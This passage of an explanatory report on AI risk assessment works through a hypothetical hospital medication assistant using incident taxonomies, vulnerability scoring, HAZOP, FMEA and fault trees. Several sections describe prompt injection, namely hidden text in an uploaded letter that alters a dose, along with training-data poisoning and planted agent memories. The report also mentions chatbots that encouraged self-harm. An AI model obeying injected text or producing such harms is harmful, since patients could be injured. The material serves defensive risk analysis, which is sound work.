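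In published results, coders agree moderately on how to classify the incidents themselves. Two of Jiao and colleagues' coders independently classified 150 of the child-related incidents. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure of agreement, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the way the system had failed. By convention, a value above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. The coders had particular trouble telling improper use from malicious use. The same confusion would matter in the hospital, because training might stop a doctor from using the assistant for the wrong patients but wouldn't stop someone from planting hidden text in a letter.

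*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) reports similar agreement, between 0.65 and 0.78, among three people who classified AI security incidents. They disagreed most about harm, and two of them had much less background than the third. But they classified only five incidents, so the result is weak evidence. Rao and colleagues' language model assigned 83% of the MIT repository's risks to the same domain as the human coders did, which is indirect evidence about the MIT taxonomy. Many of the mismatches involved risks that could reasonably belong to two domains.

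People can agree much more closely on narrower tasks. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted AI service outages into four types of cause. They used a written rulebook, revised after a trial round, and reached a kappa of 0.89 on 31 outages. Harm to people is harder to classify than the cause of an outage, so the hospital shouldn't expect the same score. It could still copy the method by having a pharmacist and an engineer classify the same near misses, rewriting the definitions where they disagree, and testing the new wording on fresh cases.

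Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a taxonomy is complete. Two people using the six categories that Rao and colleagues tried could agree every time that a software fault belongs under "representation and toxicity".

### Estimating what two teams have missed

Suppose two teams search the hospital assistant for hazards without seeing each other's notes. Team A finds 40 hazards and team B finds 30, with 20 in common, so together they have found 50. They can estimate how many remain with capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Team B found 20 of team A's 40 hazards, which suggests that it finds about half of the hazards that exist. If its 30 hazards are half of the total, the total is 60:

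Estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

About ten hazards are therefore missing from both lists. The estimate gives no clue to what they are or how dangerous they might be.

The formula assumes that a hazard on team A's list is no more likely than any other to be on team B's. Teams that think alike break this assumption, because they find the same obvious hazards and miss the same obscure ones. Suppose the assistant has 100 hazards, but both teams consist of software engineers, who would never think of 50 of them. Team A finds 40 of the other 50, and team B finds 30, or 60%. We would expect team B to find 60% of team A's 40 hazards, which is 24. The formula then gives 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Since the teams have found 46 hazards between them, they would conclude that they had missed four, when they had actually missed 54.

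Teams with very different interests can instead make the estimate too high. If team A consisted of pharmacists and team B of security specialists, they might have only five hazards in common, and the formula would give 240. Small changes in the overlap also affect the estimate. With 17 hazards in common instead of 20, it rises to 71, and with 23 it falls to 52. The teams also have to decide which entries match, which is easier if both write each entry as a source, hazard, event and harm.

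When two teams are similar, their estimate of the number of missing hazards is best treated as a minimum. A high estimate justifies more searching, but a low one is a poor reason to stop. A hospital that has to choose should prefer teams with different backgrounds because they will probably find more hazards, although their estimate will be less reliable.

### What incident databases cannot show

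A taxonomy can pass the sorting check because the incidents it would miss never reached a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters an incident must pass. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record the incident and report it. The database must then pick up the report and accept it as in scope. If a patient has a stroke after the assistant omits a blood thinner, the family may blame old age, and the case stops at the second filter. If half of the incidents that reached each filter passed it, one in 64 would enter the database.

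Mengesha and colleagues also expect these filters to make databases include sudden, dramatic harm to articulate English speakers much more often than slow or widely spread harm. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No individual has the money to pursue a case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

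Mengesha and colleagues' case study of chatbots and self-harm gives an idea of how much goes unrecorded. They looked for conversations in the United States in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, while they estimated the actual numbers at about 2.4 million and 4 million. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to other chatbots, but even with a large error, the gap between recorded and actual cases would be very large.

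Database counts can also be too high. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles. A rising count also does not mean that a technology is becoming more dangerous to use. By the same estimates, conversations about suicide or self-harm tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the proportion that went badly fell from about 60% to 33%.

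These errors in the counts matter less for checking a taxonomy than for estimating risk, because even one well-documented incident that fits nowhere can reveal a gap. A lack of such incidents is much weaker evidence that the taxonomy is complete, especially for rare events. If a faulty update that swaps two drugs happens once every 20 years on average, the chance that a five-year record contains no example is nearly 80%. Events that have never happened can't be in any record. Ziosi and colleagues compare relying on past AI incidents to expecting financial markets to repeat their past performance.

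New reporting laws will help only a little. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents but doesn't require the authorities to combine or publish them. California's SB 53 doesn't require public disclosure of incident reports either.

### False completeness

A taxonomy with neat categories can make people think they have covered everything. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, write that designers usually intend the categories to cover all relevant risks, but that this is rarely possible. Ziosi and colleagues summarise this concern as a "misleading sense of completeness" where there is no empirical data. The danger is greatest when managers see only the finished list. A hospital team may know that it never spoke to any patients, but a manager can't tell that from a table with every row filled in.

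Koessler and Schuett nevertheless strongly recommend taxonomies, because organisations that search without structure will probably miss more risks. They base this on an international standard for risk assessment, not on an experiment comparing teams with and without a taxonomy. Their advice is for companies trying to build AI with broadly human-level abilities, which they suggest should keep at least two complementary classifications of catastrophic risks and review them regularly, for example every three or six months.

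A taxonomy can also help people think of hazards that have never occurred. Koessler and Schuett describe a grid from Google DeepMind that combines technical reasons why an AI system might pursue unintended goals with the ways this could lead to catastrophe. Some combinations had no example in the literature, which gave researchers specific places to look. The hospital could make a similar grid from its list of losses and the stages of the assistant's life cycle. The team might then consider a loss of privacy after the hospital has stopped using the assistant, and ask whether old drafts would remain on the supplier's server.

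These benefits depend on people treating the taxonomy as unfinished. The hospital could list at the top the date of the last review, the number of incidents that fitted no category, and the groups of patients and staff that nobody has yet consulted.

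## What vulnerability studies find and what they leave out

Two entries on the hospital's checklist involve someone who wants the assistant to go wrong. In one, hidden text in an uploaded letter changes a dose, and in the other, a patient alters a letter to get more opioids. For decades, security specialists have done vulnerability studies to find weaknesses such people could exploit in ordinary software, and they use shared systems to name, rate and publish what they find. AI weaknesses fit those systems badly, and even a thorough study covers only some of the ways the assistant could hurt a patient.

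### How a study proceeds

The team first lists the assets, meaning anything an attacker might want to read, change or stop. The hospital's assets include the patient records, the draft lists, the assistant's access rights and the ability to send patients home on time.

Next, the team describes what the likely attackers want, know and can reach. A criminal gang might try to shut down the record system for ransom. A patient who wants opioids can only upload letters, while a curious employee already has a password. The team also records which attackers it has decided to ignore.

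A language model complicates this step because it can have several roles. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, treats models as assets, safeguards and threat actors. The hospital's model is an asset if someone might tamper with it, and a safeguard if it flags suspicious letters. It becomes a threat actor when an outsider's text steers it, because it then acts for the outsider with all the access the hospital has given it.

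The testers then search for weaknesses. They review the design, check the assistant's software against lists of known flaws, and test each entry point. With ordinary software, one failed attempt often settles whether a particular attack works. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so testers have to repeat each attempt. Suppose hidden text changes a dose once in every 50 tries on average. A test of 20 tries would have about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of missing the weakness, and testers would need about 150 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it. An attacker who sent 200 letters would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends large-scale testing that allows for this randomness.

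The team rates each weakness by how easily an attacker could use it and what the attacker would gain. It then reports the weakness, usually in private, to whoever can fix it and agrees with them on when to publish it. The assistant could require three reports, because the hospital may run the upload page, a supplier may run the application and another company may run the model. After each fix, the testers try the attack again.

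### CVE, CWE, CVSS and the national database

Organisations use four linked systems to share these findings. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly disclosed flaw a unique identifier, so that a hospital and its supplier know they are discussing the same one. The US non-profit MITRE maintains CVE with government support. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness, which Cisco defines as conditions that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. For example, failing to check what users submit is a type of weakness, and the hospital's upload page accepting a harmful file would be a resulting vulnerability.

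The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which many records still use, analysts choose values for a short list of properties and put them into a formula. When the damage stays within the system that has the flaw, the formula is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. The other four numbers reflect how the attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what access rights the attacker needs and whether a user has to take part. The score is the sum of the two results, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10, unless C, I and A are all zero, in which case the score is zero. If an attacker can easily take complete control of a system over the internet without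 a password or anyone's help, the sum is 5.87 + 3.89 and the score is 9.8.

The fourth system is the US National Vulnerability Database, run by NIST. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) explains that the database takes in new CVE records within about an hour, and that analysts then add details such as severity scores and affected product versions. The analysts can no longer keep up with the new records. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, about twice as many as another tracker counted for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of what it sees to people searching for flaws with AI.

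In April 2026 NIST gave up its goal of analysing every record in its vulnerability database. The Hacker News' *NIST Limits CVE Enrichment* (2026) reports that NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that assigned a flaw's identifier had already supplied one. NIST moved most unanalysed records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". A hospital that waits for NIST to rate a flaw may therefore wait indefinitely.

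The score alone was never enough to decide what to fix first. VulnCheck estimates that attackers use only about 1.4% of flaws, which would be roughly 1,400 of those found in 2026. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to consider evidence of attacks, how exposed their own systems are and the effect on their work. The CVE Program applies a similar test in a pilot that lets AI companies assign identifiers. These companies should not assign one if outsiders could reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has no real security relevance. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had received this authority for flaws that their models discover in certain software.

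### Why AI weaknesses fit badly

Alhajjar and colleagues identified 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI systems, covering components from training data to user interfaces. Most differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws. A programmer can fix a missing check by adding it, but a model's weaknesses often come from its data, architecture or training goals, and they can persist from one version to the next. Alhajjar and colleagues conclude that many of these vulnerabilities are only partly patchable. They rate training data as the greatest overall risk, because poisoned data can affect every product built on a model, and they describe user-facing interfaces as major points of exposure.

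CSET's *Securing AI*, an earlier study from a Georgetown University research centre, also found that patches for machine learning often fix only part of a vulnerability, at considerable expense or with a loss of performance. Suppose the supplier retrains the hospital's model to ignore instructions in letters, and hidden text now works once in 500 tries instead of once in 50. The model also starts to ignore some genuine instructions from family doctors, such as "stop the aspirin". A CVE record can list affected and unaffected versions, but the retrained model fits neither category. The CVSS score might not change, because CVSS 3.1 has only two levels of attack complexity, and an analyst could reasonably choose "high" both before and after the retraining.

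People disagree about which AI flaws should receive CVE identifiers. Under CVE policy, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The chipmaker NVIDIA argues that models usually shouldn't receive identifiers, because the real vulnerabilities are in the applications and frameworks that load them. NVIDIA has an interest in the answer because it publishes models itself, but a working group that advises the CVE Board also concluded that most problems arise in applications. The group drafted a playbook on when AI flaws should get identifiers.

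The line is hard to draw for prompt injection, in which a model treats an attacker's text as instructions. According to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security vendor Zafran, the working group's early view was that text that merely evades a filter generally shouldn't qualify, but text that exposes personal data or reveals hidden functions could. The hospital's altered dose would probably qualify, because the attacker has changed data that the hospital relies on.

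Labelling applications works well when the application is at fault. If the upload page passes letters to the model without marking them as untrusted, the supplier can change that page. Labelling works less well when the model's training data was poisoned, because if a hundred hospitals use different applications built on that model, a hundred suppliers might have to discover and report the same problem.

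Shared systems for classifying weaknesses are adapting to AI. MITRE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024) gained an entry for prompt injection, which its editors have since updated several times. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes a separate list of AI weakness types and new ways to score severity. Alhajjar and colleagues instead favor including AI vulnerabilities in global standards and call for clear criteria for classifying them.

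A count of "AI vulnerabilities" may include many ordinary bugs. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro, counts 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, about 4% of that year's total. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, separates flaws in the AI supply chain from attacks on the AI itself. The hospital should make the same distinction, because its usual software updates may deal with supply chain flaws but not with attacks on the AI.

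### Four catalogues of AI attacks and weaknesses

Several organisations have built catalogues specifically for AI. They look interchangeable, but they classify different things.

The November 2026 draft of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) catalogues attacks and defences. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST, the 2025 edition covers four broad types of attack. Evasion attacks use inputs that make a model err, poisoning attacks corrupt its training, and privacy attacks extract information. Misuse attacks, which apply only to generative AI, get a model to produce what its owner has forbidden. The new draft concentrates on AI agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. NIST (2026) is accepting comments on the draft until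 18 December.

MITRE ATLAS classifies attackers' tactics and techniques, and is modelled on MITRE's catalogue for ordinary computer systems. This helps teams rehearse attacks. In *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*, Pispa and Halunen review the catalogues available in 2024 and find ATLAS less useful for recording weaknesses. One weakness can allow several kinds of attack, so it may belong in several places in the catalogue. For example, the hospital assistant's tendency to follow instructions in letters could let one attacker change a dose and another extract a patient's history, but the hospital has only one weakness to fix.

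OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a "Top 10" for applications built on language models. Its entries are mostly weaknesses in an application, such as passing a model's output to other software without checking it. That makes it the easiest of the four for the assistant's supplier to use. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) points out that the list doesn't cover other types of machine learning. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) adds that ATLAS and the OWASP list have limited coverage of agents and of a system's life cycle. Cisco was promoting its own framework, and the organisations behind ATLAS and the OWASP list have since published more about agents.

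The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is the closest thing to a CVE list for AI. Anyone can submit a problem and receive an identifier. AVID uses "vulnerability" broadly, with categories for environmental safety and for models that nobody can explain. Pispa and Halunen object that some categories are too broad and others too narrow, and ask what the vulnerability is when a system can't explain itself. They also found that the taxonomy had no place for problems that arise after deployment, such as a deteriorating sensor.

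| Catalogue | What it classifies | Useful for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's 2026 draft | Attacks and defences | Describing attackers and agreeing on terms | Failures without an attacker |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' tactics and techniques | Planning a simulated attack | Weaknesses as such; accidental failures |
| OWASP Top 10 | Common weaknesses in language model applications | Checking an application's design | Other types of machine learning |
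| AVID | Reported problems, including some that involve no attacker | Looking up past cases | Problems that arise after deployment, as of 2024 |

The hospital could use NIST's draft to describe the assistant's attackers, the OWASP list to review the application and ATLAS to plan the tests.

### NIST's proof about fixed guardrails

Companies try to block attacks on language models with guardrails, which are rules and filters that restrict inputs and outputs. In June 2026 NIST announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". If the proof holds, no vulnerability study can show that a system will resist every attack.

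Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. The proof treats guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. It then proceeds as follows:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer.
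2. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for at least one of them. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a prompt, and output it.
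4. That search program would be short. It has to contain the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write, plus a fixed set of instructions. If *n* is a million and the instructions take 10,000 bits, the program has about 10,020 bits.
5. A program much shorter than *n* would then have output a prompt that only programs longer than *n* can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

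The result is narrower than NIST's description of it. The checker can't verify a statement about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is forbidden. A guardrail can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that would produce it. A rule that blocked every prompt would be fixed, finite and completely robust, but make the system unusable. The conclusion that some attack always gets through a *useful* set of guardrails needs a further argument. Vassilev gives an informal one, that human language is so ambiguous that attackers have practically unlimited ways to disguise what they want.

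Real systems limit the length of prompts, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and a complete list of the forbidden ones could exist in principle. Vassilev extends the theorem to this case, but the more persuasive obstacle is practical, since there are far too many possible prompts for anyone to test them all.

Vassilev's advice is sound even if the proof doesn't establish it. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make a successful attack require more resources than attackers have. The hospital should therefore date its vulnerability study and repeat the tests when the model or the guardrails change. It could also have the screen highlight every dose that differs from the hospital record, which would help the pharmacist catch a planted dose however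 it got there.

### Khlaaf's argument about safety and security

Even a vulnerability study that found every weakness would leave out many hazards, because security work protects the system from its surroundings, and many hazards come from what the system can do to those surroundings. Khlaaf argues that people who assess AI have often overlooked this difference between security and safety, and used security methods to answer safety questions.

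Khlaaf's main example is a proposal for AI bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report problems. The proposal would rank the harms of AI systems with a security scoring method such as DREAD, which stands for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Analysts typically rate a threat on each and average the results. Khlaaf objects that such scores are subjective and weren't developed with academic rigour. More fundamentally, DREAD and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rate individual vulnerabilities and don't examine the whole system's design.

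Neither CVSS nor DREAD suits hazards that arise when a system works as specified, such as the hospital's one-page limit, which leaves out creams and inhalers. The limit involves no attacker, so the CVSS ratings for attack complexity and access rights would be meaningless. The assistant would have kept its data secret, followed its instructions and stayed available, so its confidentiality, integrity and availability ratings would all be zero. That would make the overall score zero, although a patient with severe asthma could die without an inhaler. DREAD does rate damage and the number of people affected, but its other three ratings would be equally meaningless.

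Scales designed for AI can have the same limitation. Pispa and Halunen propose rating a vulnerability on seven levels, according to how far the system departs from its creator's intentions and how much control the attacker gains. The one-page limit would fall at the lowest level, "AI performs correctly", because the assistant does what the managers wanted.

CVSS has changed since Khlaaf wrote. Version 4.0, published later in 2023, lets analysts record whether an attack could injure people. This is an improvement for medical devices and factories, but it still applies only to injuries caused by somebody exploiting a weakness.

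Incident records suggest the omission matters. Huwyler sorted 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database received between May and November 2025. Of these, 27% involved unreliable outputs, which Huwyler defines as false or illogical results without outside manipulation. Another 61% were misuse, a category that includes attacks on models but also deepfakes, where the system may do what its user asks. These percentages depend on what reached the news, and Huwyler suspects that biased and gradually deteriorating systems are underreported. If so, the true share of incidents without an attacker may be higher.

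### The two meanings of "red teaming"

The borrowed vocabulary can also mislead people who commission tests. In computer security, red teaming is a realistic staged attack on an organisation, which shows how well its staff detect and respond to intruders. In AI, the term now means probing a model for harmful outputs, which the developer then uses to improve the model. Khlaaf considers this probing safety work and suggests calling it boundary testing or stress testing, because it explores how a system behaves with unusual inputs.

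A hospital that pays for "red teaming" could receive a test of its staff's response or a test of its AI assistant's outputs. One firm might break into the assistant's server at night and report that the security staff took nine hours to notice. Another might spend a week giving the assistant difficult records and report that it confuses two drugs with similar names. Neither test substitutes for the other, so the hospital should specify in the contract whether it wants one test, the other or both.

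The distinction has become less clear than Khlaaf made it. Vassilev recommends using red teams to look for prompts that get past guardrails. These teams probe a model, as AI red teams do, but their purpose is to stop attackers.

### Security findings inside a safety assessment

In Khlaaf's account, a threat can count as a hazard, so a safety assessment can include a vulnerability study and use its results. This approach is known as security-informed safety. Safety and security also share some concerns, such as privacy. The hospital benefits from combining them because neither a severity score nor an attacker's involvement shows how badly a patient could be hurt.

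Suppose the vulnerability study reports a flaw, with a CVSS score of 9.8, that lets anyone on the internet take complete control of the server where new pharmacists practise using the assistant. The server contains only invented patients and has no connection to the live system, so an attacker could do little more than spoil a training session. CVSS lets an organisation adjust the score for its own circumstances, but marking the server's confidentiality, integrity and availability as unimportant lowers it only to 8.0, which is still "high". The safety team should check that the server is isolated and shares no passwords with the live system, and the hospital can then repair it in the normal way.

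The hidden text in a letter could kill someone, but it scores much lower than the practice server. An analyst might assume that the attacker needs a patient's account, that the attack usually fails, and that it works only if the pharmacist approves the draft. If that analyst rated the loss of integrity as high, the score would be 4.8, or "medium". Another analyst, who considered the attack easy and ignored the pharmacist's approval, would get 6.5.

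| Finding | Attacker involved? | CVSS 3.1 score | Worst plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can take over the practice server | Yes | 9.8, or 8.0 after adjustment | A cancelled training session |
| Hidden text in a letter changes a dose | Yes | 4.8 to 6.5 | A patient's death |
| The one-page limit leaves out inhalers | No | None, or zero | A patient's death |

The missing blood thinner falls somewhere between the last two rows. The records connection can fail without an attack, but a tester checking whether an attacker could interrupt it might notice that the assistant drafts lists from incomplete records. The tester would probably recommend protecting the connection from attackers, which wouldn't help when it fails during routine maintenance. Blocking drafts until the full record has loaded would help in both cases.

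Attacks are difficult to add to a hazard log because attackers choose their targets and timing. An accidental dosing error can affect any patient on any day, but someone who plants a false dose can pick a patient, try repeatedly and wait for a Friday afternoon when few pharmacists are on duty. Past error rates don't predict attacks well, so the log should state which attacker the team considered and what that person could do.

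The two teams also need to review each other's safeguards, because fixing a vulnerability can create a hazard. For example, the security team could remove the vulnerability in uploaded letters by preventing the assistant from reading them, but the drafts would then omit every medicine that appears only in a letter.

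## Hazard analysis by deviation and component failure

The hospital's team needs to find the side effects of a new safeguard before introducing it, and to trace how each hazard could arise. Engineers have three methods for this, all decades older than language models. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from deviations from the intended operation, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from parts that could fail, and a fault tree starts from an unwanted result and works back to its causes.

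### HAZOP and its guide words

The chemical company ICI developed HAZOP in the early 1970s to study chemical plants, according to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018). A team from several disciplines divides the system into parts, called nodes, and chooses the parameters that matter at each one, such as the flow through a valve. The team then combines each parameter with a list of guide words. For example, combining "too much" with the flow through the valve gives the deviation "too much flow", and the team asks what could cause it, what it could lead to and what would prevent it.

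In the hospital, one node is the finished medication list and one of its parameters is the dose:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The list has no dose of the blood thinner | The records connection failed | A stroke | Block drafts until the full record has loaded |
| More | The insulin dose is ten times too high | The scanner missed a decimal point | Dangerously low blood sugar | Flag doses above the usual maximum |
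| Less | The list has only the morning dose of an epilepsy drug | The assistant merged two entries that looked like duplicates | A seizure | Show morning and evening doses separately |
| Other than | The dose belongs to a drug with a similar name | The model confused the two names | Poisoning, or an untreated illness | Show the source of each dose beside it |
| Late | The new dose reaches the record after the patient has left | A test result arrived in the afternoon | The patient keeps taking the old dose | Alert the ward when a dose changes after printing |

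Under the 2026 study protocol *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, doctors check AI-written discharge documents for similar errors: wrong dosages, missing therapies and therapies that the source documents don't support. None of the five guide words in the table would prompt a team to think of an invented medicine, so the hospital should add "as well as", another common guide word.

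Choosing the guide words is a weak point of the method. The 2018 vehicle study found none in the standard list for the tasks of an automated vehicle. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the results become questionable when the boundary is vague or very wide, or when there are too many or too few guide words. It adds that no systematic method exists for adapting the words to a new field, so the outcome depends on the expertise of whoever sets up the study.

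*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains that HAZOP also rests on the assumption that problems arise only from deviations from the design intent. The team therefore has to decide whose intent counts. A list without inhalers is correct under the managers' one-page rule, so a team using that rule would find no deviation. If the team starts from what the patient needs, it would record the missing inhaler under the guide word "no", with the page limit as the cause.

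This is harder with a machine learning model because its behaviour comes from data and a training objective. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) points out that engineers may have no explicit specification to check such a system against. The hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by applying the guide words to the medication list, because a pharmacist can say what a correct list contains.

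The best-known HAZOP of an AI technology is *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel et al., 2015), in which researchers in Austria applied the method to computer vision to find out which situations a set of test images should cover. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine vision experts worked on the analysis for a year and produced more than 900 entries. The researchers then marked where these hazards appeared in two popular datasets for stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing two images. Six algorithms performed worse at the hazards than on average.

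A follow-up paper, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel et al., 2017), extended the check to five datasets and nine algorithms. Images with hazards again tended to be difficult, and the paper listed test cases that no dataset yet covered. The checklist later grew to more than 1,000 entries, according to the thesis *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*. These results are good evidence that guide words can lead experts to real weaknesses in software, but they can't show which hazards the experts missed. Few hospitals could assign nine experts to this work for a year.

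### Structured what-if analysis

The structured what-if technique, or SWIFT, is similar to HAZOP but quicker. A facilitator takes a group through the steps of a job and asks what would happen if each one went wrong. For the hospital, the questions might include "What if the family doctor's letter never arrives?" and "What if two patients have the same name?"

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared SWIFT with a healthcare version of FMEA. They studied London clinics where pharmacists manage patients on the blood thinner warfarin, a setting close to the hospital's problem, though it didn't involve AI. Two groups applied one method each. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and both worked on the same day with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinics' work.

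The SWIFT group found 61 risks in two hours, and the FMEA group found 72 in six. The FMEA group also rated every risk and marked 42 for further analysis. But each group found less than half of the other's risks, and neither list overlapped much with the problems that staff interviews and investigations of past incidents had revealed.

If the two groups had 30 risks in common, the most that "less than half" of 61 allows, the capture-recapture formula gives a rough estimate of 146 risks in total, of which the groups found 103 and missed about 43. The true overlap is uncertain because some risks matched only partly, and one group's single entry sometimes corresponded to two of the other's. The experiment also can't show whether the differences came from the methods or the people, because two groups using the same method might have disagreed just as much. Potts and colleagues recommend using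 several methods and combining the results with other sources.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

For an FMEA, the team lists the parts of a system or the steps of a process, then records how each could fail, what would cause the failure and what effect it would have. Many teams score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, a 2026 study of how a hospital handles tissue samples during surgery, defines detection as the likelihood of noticing the failure before it reaches the next step or causes harm. A high detection score means people will probably miss the failure.

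The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, and deals with the highest numbers first. Two failures of the hospital assistant show what can go wrong:

| Part | Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Swaps two drugs with similar names | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| Print template | Cuts off the ward's telephone number | 3 | 8 | 6 | 144 |

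The swapped drugs could kill someone, while the missing number is only a nuisance, yet the two failures tie when their scores are multiplied. Multiplication treats a severity of 9 as three times as bad as a severity of 3, but the scores only rank failures.

In practice, risk priority numbers can rank a severe failure below a milder one. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, examined the Radiation Planning Assistant, an AI tool from a Texas cancer centre that plans radiotherapy. In their results, a setting that gives users the wrong permissions has a severity of 9 but a risk priority number of only 90, while biased output for some ethnic groups has a severity of 5 and a risk priority number of 105. No failure with a severity of 9 reached the study's high-risk threshold of 125.

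One remedy is to act on the most severe failures whatever their total. *Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis*, which studied the handling of trial drugs, automatically classed every failure with the top severity score as high-risk. The hospital could do the same with every failure that might kill a patient.

Nair and colleagues' study is also one of the most detailed recent FMEAs of an AI product. Experts had already analysed the planning tool twice, finding 68 failures in planning one treatment for cervical cancer and then 290 in the wider process, 126 of them specific to automation. In the new study, physicists, software developers and quality engineers used four language models to look for failures the earlier analyses had missed. The team got 190 candidate failures from the models and kept 79 after removing duplicates and irrelevant or meaningless entries.

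Only three of the 79 exceeded the threshold, and all three concerned people's responsibilities. The highest score, 360, was for a user skipping the quality checks because they assume the software has done them. Clinical users at two South African centres considered this kind of complacency plausible, although they had safeguards against it. The study shows that two careful FMEAs can miss a serious failure, but most of the additions were minor, with an average risk priority number of 36. The language models were much less useful for scoring, because they gave the same failures an average of 110.

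The occurrence score can be hard to support with evidence. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) describes omissions and invented information in AI-written discharge instructions, but doesn't estimate how common these errors were because they were hard to label reliably. Without such an estimate, a hospital that gives one of these errors an occurrence score of 2 may be guessing.

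Published analyses of more general AI systems are rarer. Ziosi and colleagues say that established hazard analysis techniques have had comparatively limited use on the most advanced general-purpose AI. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that covers AI agents as well as simpler models. It lists 12 types of failure, each with typical causes, warning signs and safeguards. For example, an agent may reuse an outdated or planted memory, which could show up as recurring unsupported statements.

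Pan and colleagues sort the failures into four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the network of agents and people around it. The table is a general starting point and doesn't score the failures, so a team still has to work out which ones apply to its system and how much they matter there.

### Fault trees and the pharmacist's miss rate

Engineers first used fault trees in 1961, to study a missile launch control system, according to Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*. The analyst writes the unwanted result at the top and connects it to its causes through logic gates. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. The tree for a wrong dose might look like this:

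- **A list with a wrong dose reaches a patient** (AND)
  - The draft contains a wrong dose: 0.5% of drafts (OR)
    - The model changes a dose: 0.3%
    - The scanner misreads a letter: 0.1%
    - The hospital record contains an outdated dose: 0.1%
  - The pharmacist misses the wrong dose: 10%

The figures under the OR gate add up to 0.5%. Adding them counts a draft with two errors twice, but the overestimate is negligible when the probabilities are this small. The AND gate multiplies 0.5% by 10%, so 0.05% of lists, or one in 2,000, reach a patient with a wrong dose.

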